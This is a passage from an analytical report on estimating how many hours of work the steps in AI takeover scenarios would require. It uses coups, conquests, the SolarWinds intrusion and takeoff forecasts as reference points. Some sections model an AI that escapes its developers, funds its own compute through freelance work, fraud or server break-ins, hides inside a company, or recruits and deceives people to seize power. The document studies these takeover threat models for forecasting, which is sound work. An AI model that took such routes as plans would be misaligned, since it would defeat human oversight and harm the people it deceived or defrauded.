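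The size of the adjustment depends on how much risk the forecaster will accept. In 2004 guidance for Britain's Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI recommended adding 40% to a railway's estimated cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

Information technology projects are probably the most relevant to scenario work. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, gives an average cost overrun of 73% for them. About 18% of the projects went badly wrong and cost an average of 447% more than planned, or roughly five and a half times the estimate. For the overall average to be 73%, the other 82% must have come in about 9% under budget on average.

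Correcting for these overruns changes a step's expected time much more than it changes an AI's chance of completing it. A step that an analyst expects to take 320 hours would take about 290 hours four times in five and about 1,750 hours otherwise, for an average of about 550. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 14% chance of completing the step if it took 320 hours, and a 13% chance averaged over the two outcomes.

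The right size of correction is also uncertain. An earlier study by Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), covered 1,471 projects and found an average overrun of only 27%, though one project in six overran by 200% on average. Both sets of figures measure cost, and part of the extra cost came from things customers added along the way, which can't happen to a scenario step with a fixed end point. Flyvbjerg also thinks some planners deliberately give low estimates to get their projects approved, which a scenario analyst has no reason to do.

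The type of project matters more than the average overrun across all projects. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report a mean overrun of 238% for nuclear waste storage, where each site is close to the first of its kind, and 1% for solar power, where builders install the same panel thousands of times. In the earlier example of thirty online shops, opening the shops is more like installing solar panels, and planning the scheme is more like a one-off project. An analyst might therefore keep the estimate of 20 hours per shop but raise the 60 hours for planning.

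The 73% correction for overruns doesn't apply to records of what a finished project took. The Manhattan Project's headcount, like any payroll record, already includes its overruns, so adding 73% would count them twice. Epoch AI's figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is a forecast, so the correction could apply, but only weakly, because the program already exists and its requirements can't change.

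## Durations of historical campaigns

Many events that resemble scenario steps, mainly coups, conquests and long computer intrusions, left no payroll or staff list, but we know roughly when they began and ended. Unlike timed tests and most software projects, they happened against people trying to stop them. Their dates give only elapsed time, but we need working time to compare them with an AI's time horizon.

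The conversion takes two more numbers. With D for the elapsed time in hours, N for the average number of people active, and w for the share of the elapsed time that each of them spent working, the labour in person-hours is

H = D × N × w

One person's working time is D × w, where D is the campaign's duration and w is the fraction of that time the person spends working. A full-time job takes up 167 of the 730 hours in a month, so w is about 0.23. Soldiers in a one-day battle may be active for nearly all of it, while a spy who checks a hidden connection for an hour a week has a w of about 0.006. Historical records usually give D, sometimes give the number of people (N), and almost never give w.

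### Seizures of power

Once a coup starts, it is usually over within days. The historian Danny Orbach's book review *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) describes the Japanese and German attempts below. The Legon Observer (1967) quotes one of the plotters in Ghana. The figures for Niger come from allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) and The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026).

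| Attempt | Soldiers | Elapsed time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | over 1,000 | four days | failed |
| Germany, July 1944 | unclear | one day | failed |
| Ghana, February 1966 | 600 | 24 hours on the move before the seizure began | succeeded |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | unclear | three days | failed |
| Niger, August 2026 | hundreds | several hours | failed |

The standard dataset covers far more coups in less detail. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, checked 14 earlier lists against historical news reports and counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Their list, which they still update, gives the country, date and outcome of each attempt but not the number of soldiers or how long the attempt took.

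A coup attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days count as failures. The seven-day threshold defines success and doesn't measure how long a coup takes, just as METR's 20 hours doesn't measure how long rogue replication takes.

The dataset also leaves out planning. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses real plots and governments sometimes invent false ones to justify repression.

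The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose study of coups Orbach was reviewing, interviewed people on both sides of several coups in Ghana. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalled that some plotters convincingly blamed their coup on an elected leader's recent behaviour, but he then learned that they had started plotting, or at least toying with the idea, years earlier. He was discussing their motives and did not estimate how many hours the plotting took.

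To guess at the size of the gap, suppose that five officers plot for two years at five hours a week, or about 520 hours each. In Ghana, no soldier spent more than 24 hours on the journey, although the 600 men together spent 14,400. An agent with the 40-hour horizon from the earlier examples has a 61% chance of completing a 24-hour task and a 10% chance of completing a 520-hour one. The soldiers had set off on what was officially a test exercise, so most were presumably following orders. An AI would have to do something closer to the plotting, which the dates leave out.

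The length of a coup also depends on what other people decide. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which officers join whichever side they expect most other officers to join. A coup can end quickly because its outcome depends only on whether the plotters convince the rest of the army that they have won. In Japan, Orbach argues, the emperor's order to put down the rebellion doomed it. Defeating the rebels still took three days, because senior generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo. The rebellion's four days were therefore mostly due to the generals' caution and are a poor measure of how much work the rebels did.

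Singh also found that coups led by senior generals were more likely to succeed, because their connections and influence help them control what other officers believe. A general takes decades to acquire that authority. It seems fair to leave out the general's professional training, as with other experts, but an AI would still need some way to make soldiers obey it. The estimate should include the work of hiring, persuading or deceiving soldiers, so the duration of the coup alone is much too low for "seize power".

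### Conquests

Conquests take years. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose later forecasts for the Automated Coder appear above, described three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). He argued that an AI might not need overwhelming power or god-like technology to take over, because small European forces had conquered large regions with only a modest advantage.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. His final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, came in May 1521, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies.
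- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Spanish dominance of the region was complete in 1572.
- Afonso de Albuquerque helped Portugal's king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and had carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers.

Cortés's allies make the labour hard to count. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, put their share of his army at 98%. The 25 months from the landing to the final assault are about 4,200 hours of full-time work for one person, so 500 to 1,000 Spaniards would have worked 2 to 4 million person-hours. If the whole army, allies included, grew by a constant percentage each month from 500 to 100,000, its average size would have been the increase divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor,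 99,500/ln(200), or about 19,000 people, for a total of about 78 million person-hours.

Whether to count the allies' work depends on who would do it in the scenario. An AI that recruits people doesn't have to do their fighting, so the negotiating and planning matter more. One commenter, citing Matthew Restall's history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, objected that local peoples were often hostile to one another and sought out allies themselves. If so, the Spaniards did not have to build much of their coalition from scratch, and 25 months would be too short for an AI whose opponents are less divided.

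The same commenter noted that the Spaniards at first left local rulers in place and took extremely long to establish direct control. The last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933. In Peru, Pizarro took the capital about a year after capturing the emperor, but Spanish dominance was not complete for decades. A scenario that ends with "the AI takes control" could correspond to either taking the capital or completing dominance, and the two durations differ by a factor of about 40.

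The longest argument was about disease. Matthew Barnett, drawing on Jared Diamond and other writers on the period, thought that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger on paper than their attackers. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its ability to organise, so its strength falls by much more than 90%.

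Kokotajlo also noted that Cortés had found allies and seized the emperor before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and that Afonso succeeded without plague or civil war to help him. Barnett thought this less remarkable because Afonso had mostly taken trading ports. After reading three history books, Kokotajlo withdrew a caveat that such conquests need "times of chaos & disruption".

The dispute over the main cause matters less for durations. Kokotajlo agrees that the Incas were in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic when Pizarro arrived, and either would have shortened the campaign. The length of Pizarro's campaign therefore probably understates how long it would take to defeat a healthy, united opponent.

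Luck is another possible explanation, but Kokotajlo argued that three such successes from one small part of the world within a few decades can't be a coincidence. When someone asked about failures, he recalled that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. The other parties never found an empire to conquer, but an analyst estimating the labour behind each success should count the years they spent too.

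The numbers also come largely from the winners. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war, and their writers may well have given the Spaniards' allies too little credit as a result. Kokotajlo himself thinks an AI takeover would mostly not be military, so conquests are a weak guide to how long it would take, even where the dates are right.

### Computer intrusions

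Network intrusions resemble scenario steps in which an AI has to stay hidden. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports each year on dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before anybody notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden much longer.

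The overall median mixes criminals, who often want to be quick, with spies, who want to stay. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intruders in one group of espionage cases stayed for nearly 400 days.

The same 122 days can represent very different amounts of work. An IT worker with a full-time job would put in about 670 hours, mostly on the employer's own tasks. A spy who spends a tenth as much time on one network would put in about 67. Counting all 2,928 hours in the 122 days as work would overstate the spy's time by a factor of 44. Kutscher's only labour figure is the more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant spent investigating incidents in 2025, which are defenders' hours.

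Two state operations have public start and discovery dates. The US government blamed one of them, a campaign against Microsoft's Exchange email software, on hackers linked to the Chinese state. It began by early January 2021 and became public two months later, on 2 March, although a security company had noticed it in January.

The other was the breach of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network software many US agencies used. The US government attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The company's chief executive first dated the earliest suspicious activity to 4 September 2019, according to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019*. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, also gives September 2019. A later GAO report moved the start back to January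 2019, again citing the chief executive. The breach was discovered in December 2020, as GAO notes, so it went undetected for either 15 or 23 months.

### SolarWinds in hours

Estimates of the number of attackers differ much more than estimates of the dates. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that "at least a thousand" skilled engineers had worked on the attack, according to Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021). Microsoft reached that number by estimating how many people the engineering steps it had seen would have needed.

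The team could also have been much smaller. OODA Loop's *1000+ Hackers Worked on SolarWinds Campaign, Microsoft Says* mentions 4,000 lines of rewritten code. COCOMO, a formula for estimating software effort, gives about 1,600 to 2,900 hours for a program of that length, or one to two people for a year. The attackers also had to choose targets, avoid detection and read what they stole, so ten people is a reasonable low estimate. Nobody has published how much of their time the attackers spent on the campaign, so the table uses a range from a tenth of full-time to full-time.

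| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 15 months (10,950 hours) | 23 months (16,790 hours) | 1.5 |
| People active | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of time worked | 2.3% | 23% | 10 |
| Total labour (person-hours) | 2,500 | 3.9 million | 1,500 |
| Working time per person (hours) | 250 | 3,900 | 15 |

On a logarithmic scale, the headcount accounts for 63% of the range in person-hours, the share of time worked for 31% and the dates for 6%. Establishing the exact start date would still leave the high estimate 1,000 times the low one, while a leaked list of the attackers' staff would reduce that ratio to 15. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for evidence about the team before trying to improve the dates.

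The high estimate is probably too high. Smith's figure of a thousand people seems to include everyone who contributed, and few of them can have worked on the attack for the whole 23 months. If they averaged three months each, the total would be about 500,000 person-hours. Microsoft was also one of the attackers' victims, so it had a reason to describe them as formidable.

The geometric mean of the two ends is about 100,000 person-hours, half the 200,000 calculated earlier for one of RAND's leading state groups. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because two of the three low values are guesses.

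The working time per person doesn't depend on the headcount, so its range is much narrower. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 17% chance of completing a 250-hour task and a 2% chance of completing a 3,900-hour one. Even 250 hours may be too long for this comparison, since there is no evidence that any one person's work was a single indivisible task.

### Errors in both directions

A campaign's duration overstates the work involved if it includes time spent waiting. Intruders wait for someone to open a file and armies wait for the weather, and more labour would not shorten these delays. Correcting for the share of time worked removes this error only if the analyst has some idea of that share.

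A campaign's recorded duration is too short if some of the work was done before the recorded start. For example, criminals who break into a network often hand it over to another group, and Kutscher reports that the median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The work did not shrink by as much, because the first group now often sets up the second group's tools during the initial break-in, so the second group can start at once. The recorded durations of coups similarly leave out the plotting beforehand.

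Lost evidence also makes campaigns look shorter than they were. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a 400-day intrusion, the records of how it began are gone. An investigator who took the oldest surviving log as the start would record 90 days, less than a quarter of the true duration.

Measuring a campaign up to its discovery date can overstate or understate how long a step takes. SolarWinds customers began receiving the altered software in the spring of 2020, about seven months after the September start date. For the scenario step "get into the customers' networks", the 15 months from start to discovery is about twice the right figure. For "stay hidden inside them", it is too short, because the attackers would presumably have stayed longer if nobody had noticed them.

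As with break-ins, leaving out failures makes the labour behind a success look too small. About half of recorded coup attempts failed, so plotters spend roughly twice as much labour per success as per attempt. Counting abandoned plots would raise the figure further. Orbach describes a society of mid-ranking Japanese officers that dropped two plots in the early 1930s when senior generals turned against them, and neither plot would appear in a dataset of overt attempts. Even Singh, who set out to study failures, did not examine several failed coups against the Ghanaian ruler Jerry Rawlings, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

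The 122-day median for espionage intrusions leaves out those that were never discovered, which are the ones that succeeded in staying hidden. If a quarter of espionage intrusions are never discovered, defenders have found only 37.5% of all such intrusions by day 122 (half of the other three quarters). The true median is longer than 122 days, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many intrusions remain undiscovered.

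The biggest difference is in the opponents, and it mostly makes the historical figures too low. Singh notes that coups are rare in rich countries and in long-established democracies and dictatorships, perhaps partly because their institutions catch plots early. Most of the recorded coups therefore happened where seizing power was easier than it would be in a country like the United States. Similarly, Mandiant's medians come from all kinds of organisations, and a leading AI company should be harder to hide in than most of them.

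An AI agent that already works inside its target could skip the months that the SolarWinds attackers needed to reach theirs. The time those attackers spent staying hidden could still be relevant.

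## Building a figure from rough calculation

Some scenario steps have no comparable timed attempt, finished project or historical campaign. For these, an analyst can break the question into simpler ones, guess the answer to each, and multiply or add the guesses. This is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The method gives a figure for almost any step, even one nobody knows much about, so the analyst also has to estimate how far off the figure could be.

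### An AI that pays for its own computing

In many scenarios, an AI has escaped its developers' control and must earn enough to rent the computers it runs on. Suppose it uses eight processors, the number in a typical AI server, for a year. That comes to 70,080 processor-hours. With p for the price of a processor-hour and e for what the AI earns from work that would take a person one hour, the human working time is

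H = 70,080 × p / e

At a guessed price of $2, the year costs about $140,000. If the AI earns between $20 and $100 per hour of human-equivalent work, it has to do about 1,400 to 7,000 hours of that work to cover the cost.

The price is easy to check. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour in October to rent Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026) lists $2.73 at one marketplace. Newer processors cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 and its B300 at $10.85 in late November.

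| Processor | Price per hour | Cost of eight for a year | Hours at $100 earned | Hours at $20 earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | $2.00 | $140,000 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| H100, price paid | $2.74 | $192,000 | 1,900 | 9,600 |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $247,000 | 2,500 | 12,400 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $667,000 | 6,700 | 33,000 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $760,000 | 7,600 | 38,000 |

The AI could choose the older processors, but a large model may not fit on eight of them. The newer ones also do more work per hour, so the difference in cost for the same work is smaller than the difference in price.

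The $20 to $100 is still an assumption, and it matters as much as the price. It could easily be too high, because finding customers takes unpaid time, and customers may not pay a human wage for work that a legal AI service would do for much less. If they paid $5 for each human hour, the H100s would take 38,400 hours to pay for. But fraud might pay far better than honest work, and an AI that broke into somebody else's servers would not need to pay for computing.

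Suppose the AI rents H100s and earns $50 an hour, so it needs 3,840 hours of work to pay for them. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have about a 2% chance of completing a single task that long. But the AI can earn the money from separate freelance jobs. If each takes a person 30 hours, it needs 128 of them and has about a 56% chance of completing each. If customers pay only for finished work, it would have to take on about 228 jobs.

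Shorter jobs waste less effort. The agent has an 86% chance of succeeding at a five-hour job, so it needs about 895 attempts to get 768 successes. Those attempts take about 4,500 hours, compared with 6,800 for the 30-hour jobs, though the agent has to find about four times as many customers.

The longest indivisible task therefore probably takes tens of hours, and might be one of the jobs or opening a bank account under a false name. Hiding from investigators for a year can't be split up like this, because one bad mistake could end the whole scheme, while a failed job costs only its fee.

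### Errors in a product

When an analyst multiplies guesses, their errors multiply too, but independent errors seldom all go the same way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors add up. Suppose each guess has a 90% interval that runs from k times below the middle value to k times above it, with a different k for each guess. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the interval for the product extends K times either way, where

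ln K = √((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …)

For five guesses that are each accurate to within a factor of three, the combined error factor K is 3 to the power √5, or about 12. An estimate of 1,000 hours then has a 90% interval of about 86 to 12,000 hours. If all five guesses were too low by the full factor of three, the true answer would be 243 times the estimate, but that is extremely unlikely unless the errors have a common cause.

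In the computing example, the prices from $2.74 to $10.85 are within a factor of two of $5.45, and the earnings from $20 to $100 are within a factor of 2.2 of $45. The middle estimate is about 8,500 hours. If both ranges are 90% intervals, K is 2.9, and the interval for the answer is about 3,000 to 25,000 hours. The figures of 1,900 and 38,000 hours, from the extremes of the sourced prices, would occur only if the price and the earnings were both at the ends of their ranges.

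The number of processors is uncertain too. If the guess of eight could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the interval widens to 1,900 to 39,000 hours. However, errors in the guesses for processors and pay may partly offset each other, because a model that needs more processors is probably more capable and can do better-paid work.

Even a 12-fold error in a task's estimated length changes the expected date by only about three and a half doublings of the time horizon, or 13 months at the recent pace. The effect on an agent's chance of completing the task today is larger. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 34% chance of completing an 86-hour task, a 6% chance at 1,000 hours and less than a 1% chance at 12,000.

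### Errors in a sum

Adding estimates gives a smaller relative error than multiplying them, because independent errors partly cancel in a sum, as they did for the thirty online shops. Suppose a scenario step has five parts, each with a middle estimate of 100 hours that is accurate to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the total will probably fall between 350 and 1,000 hours, a factor of 1.7 either way, compared with 12 for the product. If the parts all share the same error, the range is about 170 to 1,500 hours.

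Adding the middle estimates again gives too low a total, 500 hours, when the middle of the independent range is about 590. This happens because a long overrun adds more hours than a quick finish saves. For example, suppose two parts are each equally likely to take 10, 30 or 90 hours. The nine equally likely combinations total 20, 40, 40, 60, 100, 100, 120, 120 and 180 hours. The middle total is 100 hours and the average is 87, but adding the two middle values gives 60.

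This problem doesn't arise when the two numbers are multiplied, because the middle of the nine products is 30 × 30. An analyst can therefore multiply middle values to get the middle of the answer, but should use averages when adding.

The narrower interval for a sum is justified only if the list of steps is complete. If an analyst forgot to include hiding the money, the total would be too low, and estimating the other steps' ranges more carefully would not reveal the omission.

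### What people could do alone

The most developed published calculation of this kind concerns AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published alongside the AI 2027 scenario, starts after AI has automated coding, with a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. It estimates how long it would take from there to reach an AI that is far better than people at everything.

A "superhuman AI researcher" and a "superintelligent AI researcher" come between those two points. The superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 copies for every researcher at the company. The gap between the superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and the company's median researcher.

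For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years the company's researchers would need to close it without AI's help or any increase in staff or computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap, and ran simulations in which the speed-up rose from the first value to the second.

| Gap | Years without AI's help (80% interval) | Speed-up at start and end | Simulated time |
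|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5–10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| To artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

A short formula reproduces the last column. With T for the years without AI and A and B for the speed-ups at the start and end, the time is about

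T × (1/A − 1/B) / ln(B/A)

This gives 0.3 years for the 19-year gap and 0.16 years for the 95-year gap. The three simulated times add up to about nine months, but the forecast's median estimate for the whole journey is about a year, because adding medians understates the total.

The four-year estimate is based on four cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that it would need only new training exercises, which people would take about two years to build. They gave a 30% chance that it would also need more computing power than the company has, so people would first have to make training more efficient, and a 30% chance that it would need a scientific advance. They guessed about five years for each of these last two cases. They thought a scientific obstacle would take years but not decades, judging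 by how game-playing AI had progressed from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero.

The 19 years come from a calculation that assumes diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would have done the equivalent of ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matched the company's median researcher. They guessed that another five years would produce the superhuman researcher, which would raise the total by half, from 10 to 15. They assumed that the next gap, which is twice as large by definition, would require raising the total by half two more times. The total then becomes 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15.

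This calculation magnifies errors. The 80% interval for the five-year guess was 1 to 25 years. Applying the same steps to 1 and 25 years gives about 2.3 and 390 years, so a 25-fold range becomes a 170-fold one.

The interval for the last gap is even wider because the number of increases is also a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland put that gap at 1.5 times the one before, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.5. With the earlier guesses at their middle values, a multiple of 1.5 gives about 80 years and 7.5 gives about 15,000. They thought their upper figure of a million years was probably too high.

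These are all elapsed years for a whole research staff. Their other figures imply a company with about 1,700 researchers, so at 2,000 hours a year each, four years of research is about 13 million person-hours. That is close to the earlier estimate for designing the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. As with other large teams, neither figure can be compared directly with a time horizon.

### The assumed speed-ups

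The speed-ups are Fermi estimates as well. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied five factors:

- 1.5 to 3 for concentrating computing power on the most urgent project
- 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments
- 1.2 to 2 for wasting less computing power
- 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments
- 0.8 to 1 for the blind spots that copies of one AI would share

Their simulation gave 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5. The square-root rule above gives the same interval. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would have given 1.9 to 18.

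The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, with an interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt this was too high and tried two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. They adopted 25, which is far below the first method's interval. That interval allowed for errors in each factor, but not for possible overlap between them. Several of the factors are ways to get more out of the same computing power, so multiplying them may count the same gain more than once.

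A cited survey supports this explanation. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates averaged a factor of about 5, but their estimates for the individual causes of the speed-up multiplied to about 14.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. The first multiplies that factor by 7 for faster researchers, 3 for more of them, and roughly a half for lost variety. The second starts from the survey's 5, doubles it to count only progress in software, and multiplies by 2.5. The 2.5 comes from another small survey, of eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and an error in it would shift both results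 in the same direction.

Some critics objected to using such large speed-ups, arguing that if a tenth of researchers' time goes on something AI can't accelerate, progress can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI could also choose better experiments, so that each one produces more progress. That would get around the limit, but only if AI's judgement about experiments keeps improving well beyond that of the best researchers, which nobody has observed.

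Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated that getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one would take 11.5 years without AI, with an interval of 1.75 to 27 years, and one year with it. If those two estimates are consistent, they imply an average speed-up of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of 19 years and 0.3 years imply about 64. FutureSearch expected this step to involve less work but to take more time with AI, so the main disagreement was over the speed-up.

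The published intervals leave out this uncertainty because the simulations treated each speed-up as exact. The intervals also depend heavily on how quickly research gets harder. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson more recently estimated that each doubling of total research effort gives about 1.2 doublings in the value of AI's research work, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers imply about 4. Using Davidson's figure for the second gap, with everything else unchanged, would raise the 19 years to about 200 and the simulated time from about four months to three years.

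The forecasters later agreed that they had estimated this number crudely, working backwards from their guess for the first gap. In the AI Futures Project's replacement model, if only AI's judgement about experiments improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last in the middle case. In the old model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The new model still gives a 38% chance of a transition as fast as the old model's middle estimate.

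*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The calculation combines METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to with METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, the AI Futures Project had judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

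The 1.7 figure covers all AI progress, while the takeoff forecast's speed-ups cover only software, so it is not directly comparable with the 5 assumed for the superhuman coder. It is also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3. How many years people would need without AI is much harder to check, because no leading company still does its research that way.

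### A critic of the companion model

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), also published with the scenario, estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, a date the takeoff forecast assumes. In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticised the timelines model at length. The criticism shows how a calculation can go wrong even when each input looks reasonable, though it does not apply directly to the figures for how many years people would need alone.

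The main dispute was about the simpler version of the timelines model, which extends the trend in time horizons. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the current doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

t + td + td² + … = t / (1 − d)

If the first doubling of the horizon takes 5 months and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The current horizon does not affect this result, so the model would predict the same date if today's AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Titotal took this as a sign that the curve was a poor choice.

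*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published by the forecasters in December 2025, argues that an analyst who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time. On this view, doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable rather than as time passes, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should be on an earlier, slower part of the curve. This deals with the nanosecond example but doesn't supply evidence for 0.9, and a small change in that number greatly changes the result. At 0.95, the infinite horizon would arrive after 100 months.

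The forecasters have conceptual reasons to expect doublings to speed up. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually rise faster than any steady exponential. They also think that planning and correcting mistakes are similar across long tasks, so an AI that learns to manage a one-year project has learned much of what it needs for a two-year one. They later came to think that they should have given this speed-up more than 45% weight, but admitted that their intuitions about its size were weak evidence.

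Titotal was right about a separate error. The model was supposed to raise AI's speed-up of research gradually from 1.1 at present to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. It interpolated geometrically between those two figures, which gives about 3.1 at the halfway point. The forecasters had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which runs from 0.1 to 7.5 and gives a speed-up of about 1.9 halfway. Run backwards, the faulty version also gave past speed-ups below 1, which would mean AI had been slowing research down.

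Fixing that error made the expected date nine months later. After the forecasters made all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, and a few of their own, the middle estimate using Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In the takeoff forecast, fixing the same error would lengthen the first gap by only about 2%, because the speed-ups there start at 5x.

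The two sides still disagree about what such models are for. Titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on models with neither strong theory nor a good fit to data, and showed that very different curves fit the past equally well. The forecasters accepted that such different curves fit equally well, but replied that people have to plan anyway and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

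The guesses in a rough calculation are at least visible, so a critic can find a bad one. The calculation is more dangerous when readers use the result without considering the guesses behind it, as could easily happen with the 19-year figure.

### Counting workers instead of work

Some calculations that look similar measure something else. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated on the blog Cold Takes how many AI workers a developer could run after training the first AI that could do roughly any intellectual task a person can do remotely. Karnofsky took figures based on Cotra's 2020 report on computing power. Training the AI would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training computers could therefore run it for

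10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. That is several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Google. If the copies worked at human speed without a break, they would supply about 2.8 trillion hours of labour. That is some 7,000 times the earlier estimate for the whole Manhattan Project.

One reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably put in as much again once it worked. The inputs are a bigger source of uncertainty. If each input were accurate to within a factor of ten, the result would be accurate to within a factor of about 26, and even the low end would be over ten million copies.

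Karnofsky's figure of 2.8 trillion hours is the labour an AI population could supply, whereas the other estimates here are of the labour a step requires. It doesn't show that any step requires that much labour, or that AI could do the step. Karnofsky assumed that each copy had human-level skills, to argue that such AIs could defeat humanity by numbers alone.

The AI with eight processors, though, is a convenient case for comparing the labor an AI can supply with the labor it needs to supply. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so on Karnofsky's figures eight of them would run about 80 copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that half a million H100s would do the work of 1.5 million top researchers, or 24 researchers for every eight processors. At $2.74 an hour each, eight processors cost about $22 an hour, so even if human labor is worth only $20 an hour, the AI needs to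 do the work of just over one person to cover that cost.

So on either assumption, the AI would have at least 20 times the labour it needs, and would be limited instead by the number of customers and the difficulty of their jobs. Extra copies can take on more jobs at once, but they don't help with a job the model always gets wrong.

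## How far the methods agree, and which way they err

Timed attempts, expert judgement, comparable projects, historical campaigns and rough calculation can give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands for the same scenario step. Some of the gap is ordinary error, but most of it arises because each method includes different work in its estimate.

Ordinary error is easiest to measure for timings. METR estimated, from tasks that several people had finished, that about 80% of single attempts came within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which is the average time many such people would take. It also compared judged times with timings of the same tasks, and about 80% of the judgements were within a factor of four of the timings.

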